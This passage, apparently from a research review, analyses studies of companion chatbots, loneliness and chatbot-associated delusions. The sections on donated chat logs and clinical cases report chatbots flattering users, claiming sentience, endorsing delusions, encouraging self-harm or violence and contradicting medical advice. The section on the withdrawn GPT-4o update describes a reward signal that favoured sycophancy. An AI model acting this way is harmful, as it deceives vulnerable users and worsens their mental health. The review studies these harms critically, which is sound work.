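In another trial, Ruo-Ning Li, Folk, Dunn and colleagues assigned students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to a randomly chosen fellow student or write in a journal. The trial lasted two weeks, according to Lila Metko in the newsletter BrainPost. The Association for Psychological Science reports that loneliness fell most among students who talked to another student, and that talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than journaling did.

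These results are compatible with short-term relief, since a chatbot could well comfort someone for an evening and still make no difference over three weeks. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas and colleagues found that people who were lonelier beforehand felt less lonely after using a companion chatbot. Some of them would have felt better anyway, through regression to the mean, but YouTube, video games and social media did little to reduce loneliness in the same research.

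Together, the trials give no good evidence that a chatbot makes the average user lonelier. They do not rule out the small effect that the year-long panel suggests, because no single trial combined a large sample, a group of non-users and a duration of months.

### Kinds of companion users

Even if the average effect is near zero, some users may benefit while others are harmed. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 people who had used companion chatbots at least weekly for a month or more. Most had started out of curiosity or for entertainment, and only about 12% for companionship.

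People with longer chatbot sessions were slightly lonelier, with a correlation of 0.10, which accounts for 1% of the variation in loneliness. The link was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for personality, social network and other factors. Neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood) and a small social network predicted loneliness much more strongly.

Liu and colleagues then used a clustering algorithm to sort the users into seven types. Two of these, "fulfilled dependent users" (18% of the sample) and "lonely moderate users" (14%), both scored high on problematic use, which covers signs such as losing control over one's use. But the fulfilled dependent users were less lonely than average, while the lonely moderate users were much lonelier. Liu and colleagues conclude that similar patterns of use can lead to very different outcomes.

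The survey cannot support this conclusion, because participants answered it only once. It also grouped people partly by how lonely they were, so it was likely to produce both lonely and non-lonely types of dependent user. The types also overlap. Their silhouette score, which is close to 1 when people resemble their own group far more than any other, was −0.04. A typical participant was therefore about as similar to people in a neighbouring group as to people in their own. The seven types are best seen as descriptions of users one might meet, not as separate kinds of people with separate risks.

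Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Overall, people who used it more intensively reported higher well-being. But the 12% who named companionship as their main purpose reported lower well-being than other users, and their well-being was lower still if they used the chatbot intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves.

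Zhang and colleagues found that users with smaller social networks were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, although the traits in their statistical model explained only about 3% of the differences in who did so. Valkenburg and Peter's model predicts that the traits that lead people to a certain kind of media also make them respond more strongly to it. The study supported the first part of this prediction but not the second, since seeking companionship did not make the link between a small network and low well-being stronger or weaker.

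All of these are correlations from a single survey. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* calls the disclosure result striking because opening up tends to have the opposite effect in human relationships. Zhang and Zhao suspect that a chatbot cannot reciprocate or respond properly to emotional conversations. But people in distress have more troubles to tell a chatbot about, which would produce the same correlation even if disclosure helped them.

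### Personality, trust and age

Neurotic users in Liu and colleagues' survey were lonelier, but neurotic people are generally lonelier whether or not they use a chatbot, so this finding doesn't show that chatbots affect them differently. A trait matters for amplification only if the chatbot's effect varies with the trait.

In a month-long study, Fang and colleagues found that people who became emotionally attached more easily tended to end the month lonelier, and that people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it. These correlations were exploratory, and dependence may itself increase trust.

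Guingrich and Graziano tested several preregistered predictions. They divided the Replika users into a more vulnerable group of 31 and a less vulnerable group of 47, based on mental health, loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism and social health. The more vulnerable group did not report a greater impact on their social lives. With so few people, this is weak evidence that the two groups were equally affected.

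People who wanted company at the start were more likely to attribute a mind to Replika (a correlation of 0.40), and those who did reported larger effects on their relationships (0.52). Guingrich and Graziano propose that wanting company leads people to see the chatbot as humanlike, which increases its influence.

Two other results make this less convincing. The correlation between attributing a mind and reporting an impact also appeared among people who had played word games (0.33), so part of it may come from a tendency to give high answers to both kinds of question. People who saw Replika as more humanlike believed that it had affected their relationships, mostly for the better, but their scores on the separate social health scale were no different from those of people who saw it as less humanlike.

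A 2026 study used personal traits, including trust in AI, agreeableness and extraversion, to predict how much people changed their opinions. The model explained about a third of the variation in opinion change (R² = 0.34). But agreeable people might change their answers more than others between two surveys even if they hadn't used a chatbot. To identify the people a chatbot influences most, researchers would have to show that a trait predicts change more strongly among chatbot users than in a control group.

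Fisher and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI were influenced less by politically slanted chatbots. This is also a correlation, and people who know about AI probably differ from others in education and interest in technology. The warning labels that Ibrahim and colleagues tested gave people some knowledge of a chatbot's bias but did not clearly reduce its influence. People who know about AI may therefore be harder to influence more because of these other differences than because of what they know.

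The largest gap in the evidence concerns adolescents. The panel, the ChatGPT and Replika trials and both surveys of companion users enrolled only adults. Age made no difference to loneliness among Liu and colleagues' participants, who were 18 to 73, but this is a poor guide to 14-year-olds. Randomised trials with people as young as 15 have tested whether chatbots can relieve mental distress or improve health behaviour, but they do not show what happens to lonely teenagers who choose to use a companion. Much of the public concern comes from individual cases, including a teenager's suicide in 2024 after extensive use of Character.AI. Such cases are a strong reason to investigate, but they cannot show how often chatbots harm adolescents or whether adolescents are more susceptible than adults.

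### A test for differential susceptibility

To test Belsky's prediction that the same users lose most from a bad chatbot and gain most from a good one, researchers need to measure a user trait beforehand and then compare at least two kinds of chatbot or two levels of use.

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers randomly assign lonely users and other users to a badly designed chatbot, a well-designed one or none. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each chatbot changes users' social connection on a 100-point scale, compared with no chatbot.

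| Users | Bad chatbot | Good chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Users who are not lonely | −2 | +2 |
| Lonely users, if they are more susceptible in both directions | −6 | +6 |
| Lonely users, if they are only more vulnerable | −6 | +2 |

Let X be the quality of the chatbot, from −1 for bad to +1 for good, and let Z be 1 for lonely users and 0 for others. The numbers then follow the equation

effect = b₁X + b₂Z + b₃XZ.

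The last term is the interaction. If b₃ is not zero, chatbot quality affects one group more than the other, and the lines for the two groups cross where X = −b₂/b₃. With susceptibility in both directions, b₂ is 0 and b₃ is 4, so the lines cross at X = 0, in the middle of the range. With vulnerability alone, b₂ is −2 and b₃ is 2, so they meet only at X = 1, where the good chatbot helps both groups equally. To confirm Belsky's theory, researchers therefore need, as well as an interaction, lines that cross well inside the range they observed and groups that differ reliably on both sides of the crossing.

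When the trait is loneliness itself, researchers also have to compare effects instead of final scores, because lonely people usually begin with much lower social connection. Even if they gained and lost three times as much as everyone else, their final scores could stay lower with both chatbots, and the lines would never cross.

No chatbot study described here passes this test. Liu and colleagues' survey comes closest to the right shape. Longer sessions went with more loneliness mainly among people who felt strongly drawn to the company of someone close to them. With both variables in standard deviations, the part of their model that matters here is

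loneliness = 0.060 × session length − 0.067 × attraction + 0.054 × session length × attraction.

For people one standard deviation above average in attraction, predicted loneliness rises from −0.18 with short sessions (one standard deviation below average) to +0.16 with very long ones (two above). For people one standard deviation below average in attraction, it hardly changes, from 0.06 to 0.08. The high-attraction group is predicted to be less lonely than the low-attraction group until sessions reach about 1.2 standard deviations above average length, and lonelier beyond that.

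This is weak evidence for a crossover. The interaction only just reached significance (p = 0.049) in an exploratory analysis of many variables. The coefficient of −0.067, which determines where the lines cross, could also be due to chance (p = 0.09). Since 78% of participants had sessions of half an hour or less, the lines probably cross among the few who had long sessions. Participants also chose their own session lengths, so the slopes may not reflect any effect of the chatbot.

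Shi and colleagues' experiments randomly assigned the conversation partner, which makes the interaction they found between preference and partner more trustworthy. Among people assigned an AI, those who had chosen one rated the conversation as more empathetic and enjoyable than those who had wanted a human. Among people assigned a human, ratings did not differ significantly by initial choice, so those who preferred AI rated the AI higher without rating the human significantly lower. The thirty-decision experiment found a similar pattern for frequent users. Their choices converged more than other people's with the default chatbot, but both groups' choices converged about equally little with the flattering one.

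Small samples make a crossover hard to find. If researchers split a trial into two equal halves by a trait, the difference in effect between the halves has twice the margin of error of the overall effect. The Replika trial could reliably detect an overall effect of 0.45 standard deviations, so it could reliably detect a difference between two such halves only of about 0.9 or more. To detect a difference of 0.2 between lonely and other users, a trial comparing a good chatbot with a bad one would need roughly 3,100 people, and more if it included a group without a chatbot. Even a trial that large would be too small to study harms that affect perhaps one user in several thousand, as delusional beliefs might.

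## Chat logs of people who became delusional

Researchers cannot ethically try to make people delusional, so the evidence on chatbots and delusions comes from simulations, chat logs that users donated afterwards, and medical records. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. It is one symptom of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thinking. Journalists often use the term "AI psychosis", but it is not a diagnosis.

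### A shared delusion

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025; final version 2026) proposed in *Technological folie à deux* that a user and a chatbot can strengthen each other's false beliefs. They use "belief" for the chatbot only as shorthand for the views it expresses. Folie à deux is the psychiatric term for two people sharing and reinforcing the same delusion. With a chatbot, it might begin when a user voices a suspicion, for example that his colleagues are plotting against him. A sycophantic chatbot treats the suspicion as reasonable. The user becomes more convinced and writes something stronger, and the chatbot adapts to that in turn. In British clinics, two of the researchers had met patients with emerging psychosis or mania whose chatbot use seemed to follow this pattern.

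People with mental illness are expected to be at greater risk, partly because people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. A small change in how strongly someone reacts to evidence can have a large effect. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, each misleading report multiplied the user's odds of a falsehood by 1.5, and it took a surplus of 12 such reports to convince her. If each report had multiplied her odds by 3, a surplus of five would have been enough. People with psychiatric diagnoses are also lonelier on average, so they may talk to chatbots for longer and have fewer friends to contradict them.

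Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user with a set level of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. Each user began by saying that their team had not invited them to lunch and that this felt intentional. The researchers gave the chatbot one of six roles, some with instructions to reinforce paranoia and others with instructions to ask questions. The conversations lasted ten turns, and another copy of the model rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

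Paranoia in a user's message predicted paranoia in the chatbot's next message with a coefficient of 0.450, and the coefficient from chatbot to user was 0.374. Multiplying the two gives 0.17, so a rise in the user's paranoia came back to the user at about a sixth of its original size. On its own, this feedback soon dies out. By the same reasoning as for loneliness and chatbot use, paranoia would keep growing only if each side also carried over at least about 60% of its own earlier level.

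The simulations are good evidence that GPT-4o-mini adapts to a paranoid conversation partner, but, as Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge, they are much weaker evidence about people. A language model playing a worried employee continues the text in front of it, and if that text is growing more paranoid, another paranoid message is a natural continuation. A real employee remembers how the team behaved last week and can stop chatting.

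### Nineteen people and their conversations

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested the hypothesis on real conversations. Nineteen people donated logs containing 390,447 messages, 180,921 from the users and 209,526 from chatbots. Many belonged to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel chatbots have harmed them, and journalists referred others. Ten people mainly used GPT-4o and one used GPT-5. The model is unknown for the other eight.

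*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes 4,761 conversations from the chat logs of 19 people. Half of the conversations had about 14 messages or fewer, but some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. Nine of the 19 people developed pseudoscientific theories, such as about travelling faster than light, and nine had long discussions about whether AI is sentient. Six performed rituals, four believed that they had supernatural powers, and three felt that someone was watching them. All 19 wrote at some point as if the chatbot were conscious, and in 18 of the logs the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as conscious.

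The starting points differed. One person began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. Another became convinced that AI was conscious and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages. Their definition is broad, since it includes summarising what the user has just said, which good listeners also do. The chatbots attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, which is a narrower and more revealing figure. For example, one person was told that an insight was the kind of thing that becomes intellectual property worth billions.

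The chatbots also returned affection. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and about four times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. The longer conversations fit the step in Slater's spiral where stronger attachment leads to more use. But a person absorbed in a conversation may both say affectionate things and keep typing, without one causing the other.

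These users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, but encouraged or assisted self-harm in 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages. The chatbots encouraged these thoughts in a third of cases and discouraged violence in only a sixth.

### Labelling the messages

To study how delusions develop within a conversation, Mehta and colleagues used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion, given the three messages before it. They defined endorsement as apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible, excluding jokes, fiction, metaphors and hypothetical remarks. The model labeled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

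The labels are only moderately reliable. When the language model labelled a user's message as delusional, at least two of three human raters agreed 67% of the time. The model found 80% of the user messages that the raters considered delusional. For chatbot messages, the figures were 75% and 82%. The raters also often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.53 for user messages and 0.60 for chatbot messages.

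Random labeling mistakes would mostly make the pattern harder to see, but some of these mistakes may not be random, because a message's label depends partly on what the chatbot has just written. For example, "that makes sense" looks like an endorsement of a delusion after a reply about cosmic destiny, but not after one about tax returns. Reading the message in context is often right, but it can also make mere politeness look like the chatbot's influence on the user.

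### Four paths of influence

A delusional message can make later ones more likely in four ways. The user can influence the chatbot, the chatbot can influence the user, and each can influence its own later messages. Mehta and colleagues gave each of these paths a running total, z. Every new delusional message adds 1 to the total, which then shrinks by a fixed proportion each turn:

new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + number of new delusional messages).

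A high decay rate λ means the influence fades quickly. The model counts the turns of whichever side is being influenced, and z resets to zero when a new conversation starts.

The totals then raise the log-odds, or the logarithm of the odds, that the next message will endorse a delusion. For a user's message,

log-odds = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂.

Here α is the starting level, z₁ is the influence of the chatbot's messages, z₂ is the influence of the user's own earlier messages, and the two βs are the strengths of those influences. An equation of the same form describes the chatbot's messages. Adding 0.7 to the log-odds roughly doubles the odds.

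| Path | Strength β | Decay rate λ | Turns until half the influence is gone | Average influence in the logs (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The user's influence, with a strength of 5.68, has already decayed once by the time the chatbot replies. One delusional message from the user adds 5.68 × e^(−1.51), or 1.25, to the log-odds that the next reply is delusional. For the average participant, this raises the probability of a delusional reply from 7% to 21%. In the other direction, one delusional reply adds 1.25 × e^(−0.86), or 0.53, and raises the probability that the user's next message is delusional from 5% to 8%.

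The user's influence on the chatbot starts higher but fades faster. After t turns the two influences are 5.68e^(−1.51t) and 1.25e^(−0.86t), which are equal when

t = ln(5.68/1.25) / (1.51 − 0.86) = 1.51/0.65 ≈ 2.3.

| Turns after one delusional message | User's influence on chatbot | Chatbot's influence on user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
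| All later turns added together | 1.61 | 0.92 |

The chatbot's influence on the user is thus the larger one from the third turn onwards, and Mehta and colleagues conclude that chatbots influence people for longer than people influence chatbots. Their estimates support this, but both influences are very small by then, since an addition of 0.09 raises the odds by only about 10%. Over all later turns combined, a single delusional message from the user still influences the chatbot more than one from the chatbot influences the user.

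In the actual conversations, the average influence was nevertheless higher from chatbot to user (0.38, 95% interval 0.21 to 0.48) than from user to chatbot (0.24, 95% interval 0.11 to 0.48). This seems to be mainly because the chatbots wrote 59,822 delusional messages and the users 27,677, so users had many more to react to. The intervals overlap widely, so it is uncertain which average was really larger.

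The figure of 0.92 is also the upper limit on the combined influence of repeated delusional replies. If a user received one every turn, each new reply would eventually only replace the influence that had faded from earlier ones. Without counting the effect of the user's own earlier messages, even an endless run of such replies would raise the average user's rate of delusional messages from 5% to about 11%. The user's own messages can push the rate higher because their effect on what the user writes next lasts longer. But in this model each influence builds up and then levels off, as Slater expected of most spirals.

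### A loop or an echo

To test whether the chatbots merely echoed their users, Mehta and colleagues compared their full model with one that removed the path from chatbot to user. In the reduced model, users' delusions could affect what the chatbots wrote, but the chatbots could not affect what users wrote next.

The comparison uses the log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model predicts the data. Values closer to zero are better. The log-likelihood was −130,192.91 for the one-way model and −128,698.67 for the two-way model. Twice the difference is about 2,988. If the extra path made no difference, this figure would exceed 16 by chance only about once in a thousand times.

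The chatbots' messages therefore clearly help to predict what users write next, even when the model includes what the users wrote before. With 180,921 user messages, though, a weak link would also pass this test. The average influence of 0.38, which raises the odds of a delusional message by a little under half, is a better measure of the link's importance.

The chatbots' influence on their own later messages was much larger. It averaged 1.09, which roughly tripled the odds that a reply would endorse a delusion. For a quarter of all chatbot messages it exceeded 2, which multiplies the odds more than sevenfold. The users' influence on themselves exceeded 2 in fewer than 3% of their messages. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that a user sets in motion and that then keeps the delusion going.

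A chatbot may keep endorsing a false belief because it works from the earlier conversation each time it replies, including its own previous answers, and developers generally want those answers to be consistent. Geng and colleagues' tests, in which GPT-5 often reversed its stated views over a long conversation, also suggest that accumulated text can influence what a model says. If this is right, making a chatbot less inclined to agree with users would solve only part of the problem. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after it has endorsed something false, whereas existing tests typically check how it answers a simulated user who is prone to delusions.

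But the subject of a conversation could produce much the same pattern. Moore and colleagues describe a user who asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, and then pasted this message into one conversation after another. The pasted text might prompt many mystical replies without any of them causing the next. The model allows for differences between people but not between one person's conversations, so a run of such replies would raise its estimate of the chatbot's influence on itself. The estimate of 1.09 probably includes some of this effect.

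### Whether it would have happened anyway

These 19 people might have become delusional even if they had never used a chatbot. If so, the chatbot supplied the content of their delusions but didn't cause the illness. A 1919 paper described patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and radio and television later appeared in delusions without necessarily causing them. A patient today might similarly come to believe that a chatbot is conscious.

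Chat logs can show a chatbot encouraging a delusion, but not how far the person's belief would have gone without the chatbot, so they do not settle whether the chatbot amplified it. Mehta and colleagues also point out that contradicting a delusion, the obvious alternative to encouraging it, often does not work.

The order of messages can rule out part of the rival account, that the chatbots were pure echoes of their users. If they had been, their messages would not have improved predictions of what users wrote next. Statisticians call one series a "Granger cause" of another if it improves predictions in this way. A Granger cause may not be an actual cause, because something outside the model may drive both series.

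In a hypothetical case, a man who is becoming manic asks a chatbot at two in the morning why he keeps seeing the number 11. The question itself is not delusional. The chatbot replies that the universe is sending him a signal, and he answers that he knew it all along. Because the chatbot's delusional reply came before his delusional message, the model attributes influence to the chatbot. Yet he may have held the belief for hours before he typed the question. Or he might have dropped the idea if the chatbot had told him that people notice a number more once they start looking for it. The labels cannot distinguish these cases because they record only what people write.

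The sampling limits the result further. People donated their logs because they felt that a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers excluded logs without apparent delusions. People whose chatbot talked them out of a strange idea had no reason to join the support group, and people who laughed at the same flattery are missing too. The logs therefore cannot be used to estimate how often such conversations end in delusion, and they probably overstate how strongly chatbots influence users in general.

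The chat logs also contain little information about the people who wrote them. Only four participants gave their age and sex, and the researchers had no official diagnoses or medical outcomes, so they could not compare people who had been ill before with people who had not. Mehta and colleagues did not examine what happened after a chatbot refused to go along with a delusion or corrected it. If users tended to write fewer delusional messages after a correction than after an endorsement, that would at least suggest that a different chatbot could have helped.

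### Prior illness and new cases

Medical records fill some of this gap, since doctors usually note when symptoms began. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco described probably the first clinical case published in a peer-reviewed journal (UCSF, 2026). A young woman with no history of psychosis became delusional during intense chatbot use. However, she had a mood disorder, took prescription stimulants, was short of sleep, and described herself as prone to magical thinking. The psychiatrists call such cases "AI-associated" because they do not know whether chatbot use or psychosis comes first.

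In other cases the illness clearly came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. He avoided drinking water for fear of dissolving the messages. Doctors had already diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed medication when he began to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot therefore cannot have caused his illness, though it may have made it harder to treat.

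Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, report on a man in his thirties whose mania was mainly caused by substance use. The chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Contradicting medical advice is a more specific danger than flattery, because a patient who trusts the chatbot over his doctors may refuse treatment.

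Newspaper accounts usually contain less medical detail. A specialist interviewed by Harvard University (2026) warned against drawing too many conclusions from them, because they may leave out a family history of delusions or schizophrenia.

Two hospital systems have searched their records for such cases. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients' records for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 patients, most often by worsening their delusions. The researchers stress that they have not established a causal link.

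*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* (2026), by Zachary Bergson and colleagues, describes a more detailed search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The researchers looked for AI-related words in the records of patients who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They narrowed the results to people diagnosed with psychosis, and three raters then read the notes and sorted 73 patients into three groups.

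| Patients | Number | In their first episode of psychosis |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis that the raters linked to chatbot use | 28 | 61% |
| Chatbot use with no apparent effect on the psychosis | 17 | 18% |
| Delusions about AI, but no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 29% |

Some patients had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, so the rival account is sometimes right. AI, like radio before it, can become the theme of a delusion even if the patient has never talked to a chatbot.

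The raters also judged what part the chatbot played in the 28 cases they linked to its use. Lee reports that it worsened existing symptoms in 18 of them and set off new ones in only 3. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that the chatbot was mainly the object of the delusion in about a fifth of the cases.

Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, but the raters thought that the chatbot had triggered new symptoms in at most three of these. The other 14 or more seem to have had symptoms already, or to have become delusional about the chatbot itself. The high share of first episodes therefore does not show that chatbots make healthy people psychotic. A first episode often develops over weeks or months, and a person can talk to a chatbot throughout that time before seeing a doctor.

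The study comes closer than the donated logs to showing who is vulnerable, but it doesn't test whether chatbot use caused the symptoms to worsen. Raters working from doctors' notes called a chatbot an "amplifier" if it appeared to have worsened existing symptoms, and nobody has clinically validated their rating system. The 17 patients with neutral use can't serve as a control group, because the raters put them in that category for having shown no effect. Doctors may also ask new patients more questions about recent habits, which would make chatbot use more visible in first episodes. The 28 cases among 215,712 mental health patients are probably an undercount, because chatbot use appears in the notes only if someone brings it up.

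Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers link this to the model's sycophancy, but over the same period the number of chatbot users grew and doctors became more alert to the problem. The dates alone are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis might be vulnerable because the experience is confusing and they are "hungry for answers". A chatbot can provide an explanation at any hour, and if it elaborates on what the person already suspects, it may help turn a vague sense that something is wrong into a definite belief. This vulnerability comes from a phase of illness more than from a lasting personality trait, so a questionnaire about traits could miss it.

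The same state might also make people receptive to a good answer. Mehta and colleagues favour a stress-vulnerability explanation, in which chatbots push people who are already at risk towards illness. But the Danish researchers also found patients who used chatbots in possibly constructive ways, such as understanding their symptoms or feeling less alone. If people in early psychosis benefited more than other patients from a chatbot that encouraged them to sleep, question the new idea and see a doctor, Belsky's theory would fit them better than vulnerability alone. The hospital records are not enough to test this, because they do not compare different kinds of chatbot.

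## The withdrawn GPT-4o update and measurement in deployed chatbots

Companies can compare versions of a chatbot on a larger scale than hospitals and universities can, because they test new versions on some of their users before release. OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o this way in April 2025. The trial users seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it to everyone. Four days after the release started, the company began to withdraw the update because it was too sycophantic.

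### How the update got through

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, reports that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

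A small change in how reward signals are weighted can have this effect. As an invented example, suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal but 3 points higher on user ratings. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the flattering answer is 0.2 points behind (−0.8 + 0.6). At 30% it is 0.2 points ahead (−0.7 + 0.9), so training favours flattery. OpenAI did not say how much each change contributed, but it suspects that user ratings favoured agreeable answers. It also saw cases in which memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory does so in general.

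OpenAI's automated tests before release covered personality and skills such as mathematics and coding, and the results looked good, but none of the tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran a small A/B test, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. Some of its expert testers felt the model was slightly off, though they worried more about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

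OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version. OpenAI wrote that the withdrawn version had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

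Neither account reports whether any user's opinions, decisions or health changed, so the case is not evidence that the chatbot amplified users' dispositions or beliefs. It does show that a company can accidentally make a chatbot noticeably more sycophantic and release it to some 500 million weekly users.

### What OpenAI changed

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and offer more personalisation. Neither remedy is certain to help. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants still rated a sycophantic chatbot as more helpful after three weeks, so optimising for long-term satisfaction may also reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that user profiles increased unwarranted agreement in every model they tested, although letting users choose a chatbot's personality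 is different from storing facts about them.

The second account contains more direct remedies. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with personality or reliability as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B results were good. It also promised to announce small updates. It had not announced this one because it expected the effect to be subtle. By November 2025, OpenAI's pre-release review also covered emotional reliance and signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, according to the GPT-5.1 safety report.

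### What approval misses

People may approve of a conversation because it flattered them, so their approval cannot show whether the flattery did harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested how approval and harm are related in *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study of real conversations with its chatbot Claude. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could lead a user to believe something false, hand over moral judgements to the chatbot, or act against their own values.

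Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these kinds of harm. Ratings were also above average when a user appeared to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, probably because many of these users expressed regret. Ratings therefore seem to reflect harm only when users notice it. The comparison is rough, since people choose which conversations to rate and may have liked something other than the harmful part.

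OpenAI's A/B test was suitably structured to measure amplification, but the company recorded ratings, preferences and usage rather than changes in opinion. Asking the same users about their opinions before the test and again some weeks later could have shown whether the more sycophantic version pushed them further towards views they already held.

### Company counts of troubling conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress.

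| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The user figure for suicide covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Based on more than 800 million weekly users, Platformer calculated that the first row corresponds to 560,000 people a week and each of the other two to 1.2 million.

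Many of these people may have been flagged wrongly, because the signs are so rare. Suppose 2 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5 in every 10,000 other users would flag about 6.8 users in 10,000. This is close to the published 0.07%, but nearly three quarters of those users would have been flagged wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find enough real cases, and that later estimates may not be comparable with these.

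Even a perfect classifier could not show whether the symptoms or the chatbot use came first, which is also unclear in many of the clinical cases. A rise in the figure could mean that ChatGPT was harming more people, or that more people who were already ill had started to use it.

OpenAI also measured how ChatGPT responds to such users. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, automated grading found that 92% of the updated GPT-5's responses met the company's standards, compared with 27% for the August version. Clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesirable responses. The clinicians agreed with one another about which responses were desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI picks hard cases for such tests, so the 8% failure rate does not carry over to ordinary conversations. The tests did not measure what users believed afterwards.

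Anthropic's figures come from 1.5 million Claude conversations between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the disempowerment potential of the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. This category includes confirming a delusion or supplying invented information. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief.

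The 0.076% figure is a share of conversations, while OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of users, so the two are not directly comparable. If a typical user has ten conversations a week and a flagged user has one worrying conversation in ten, 0.07% of users corresponds to only 0.007% of conversations.

Disempowerment potential was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development. When Claude distorted a user's view of reality, it usually validated what the user already believed and rarely invented facts. Most users in these conversations sought validation and built on it, and the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. This is how a reinforcing spiral would look within a single conversation. But the researchers selected these conversations for their distortion, so, as with the donated chat logs, cases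 in which the chatbot talked someone out of a strange idea are probably missing.

The ratings are also less reliable than they appear. More than 95% of them fell within one severity level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a classifier that rated everything "mild" would also be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

Sharma, McCain and colleagues think their figures for users who were actually affected are probably a lower bound, because people may act on a false belief later without telling Claude. But some of the users counted would have adopted the belief anyway, so the figures are not a lower bound on the harm that Claude caused. They also don't measure amplification, because they cover distorted views of reality. That includes cases where a chatbot talks an undecided person into a conspiracy theory, but not cases where it makes someone surer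 of something true. To tell whether a chatbot had amplified a leaning, the researchers would need to know what the person believed earlier, but they analysed each conversation on its own for privacy reasons.

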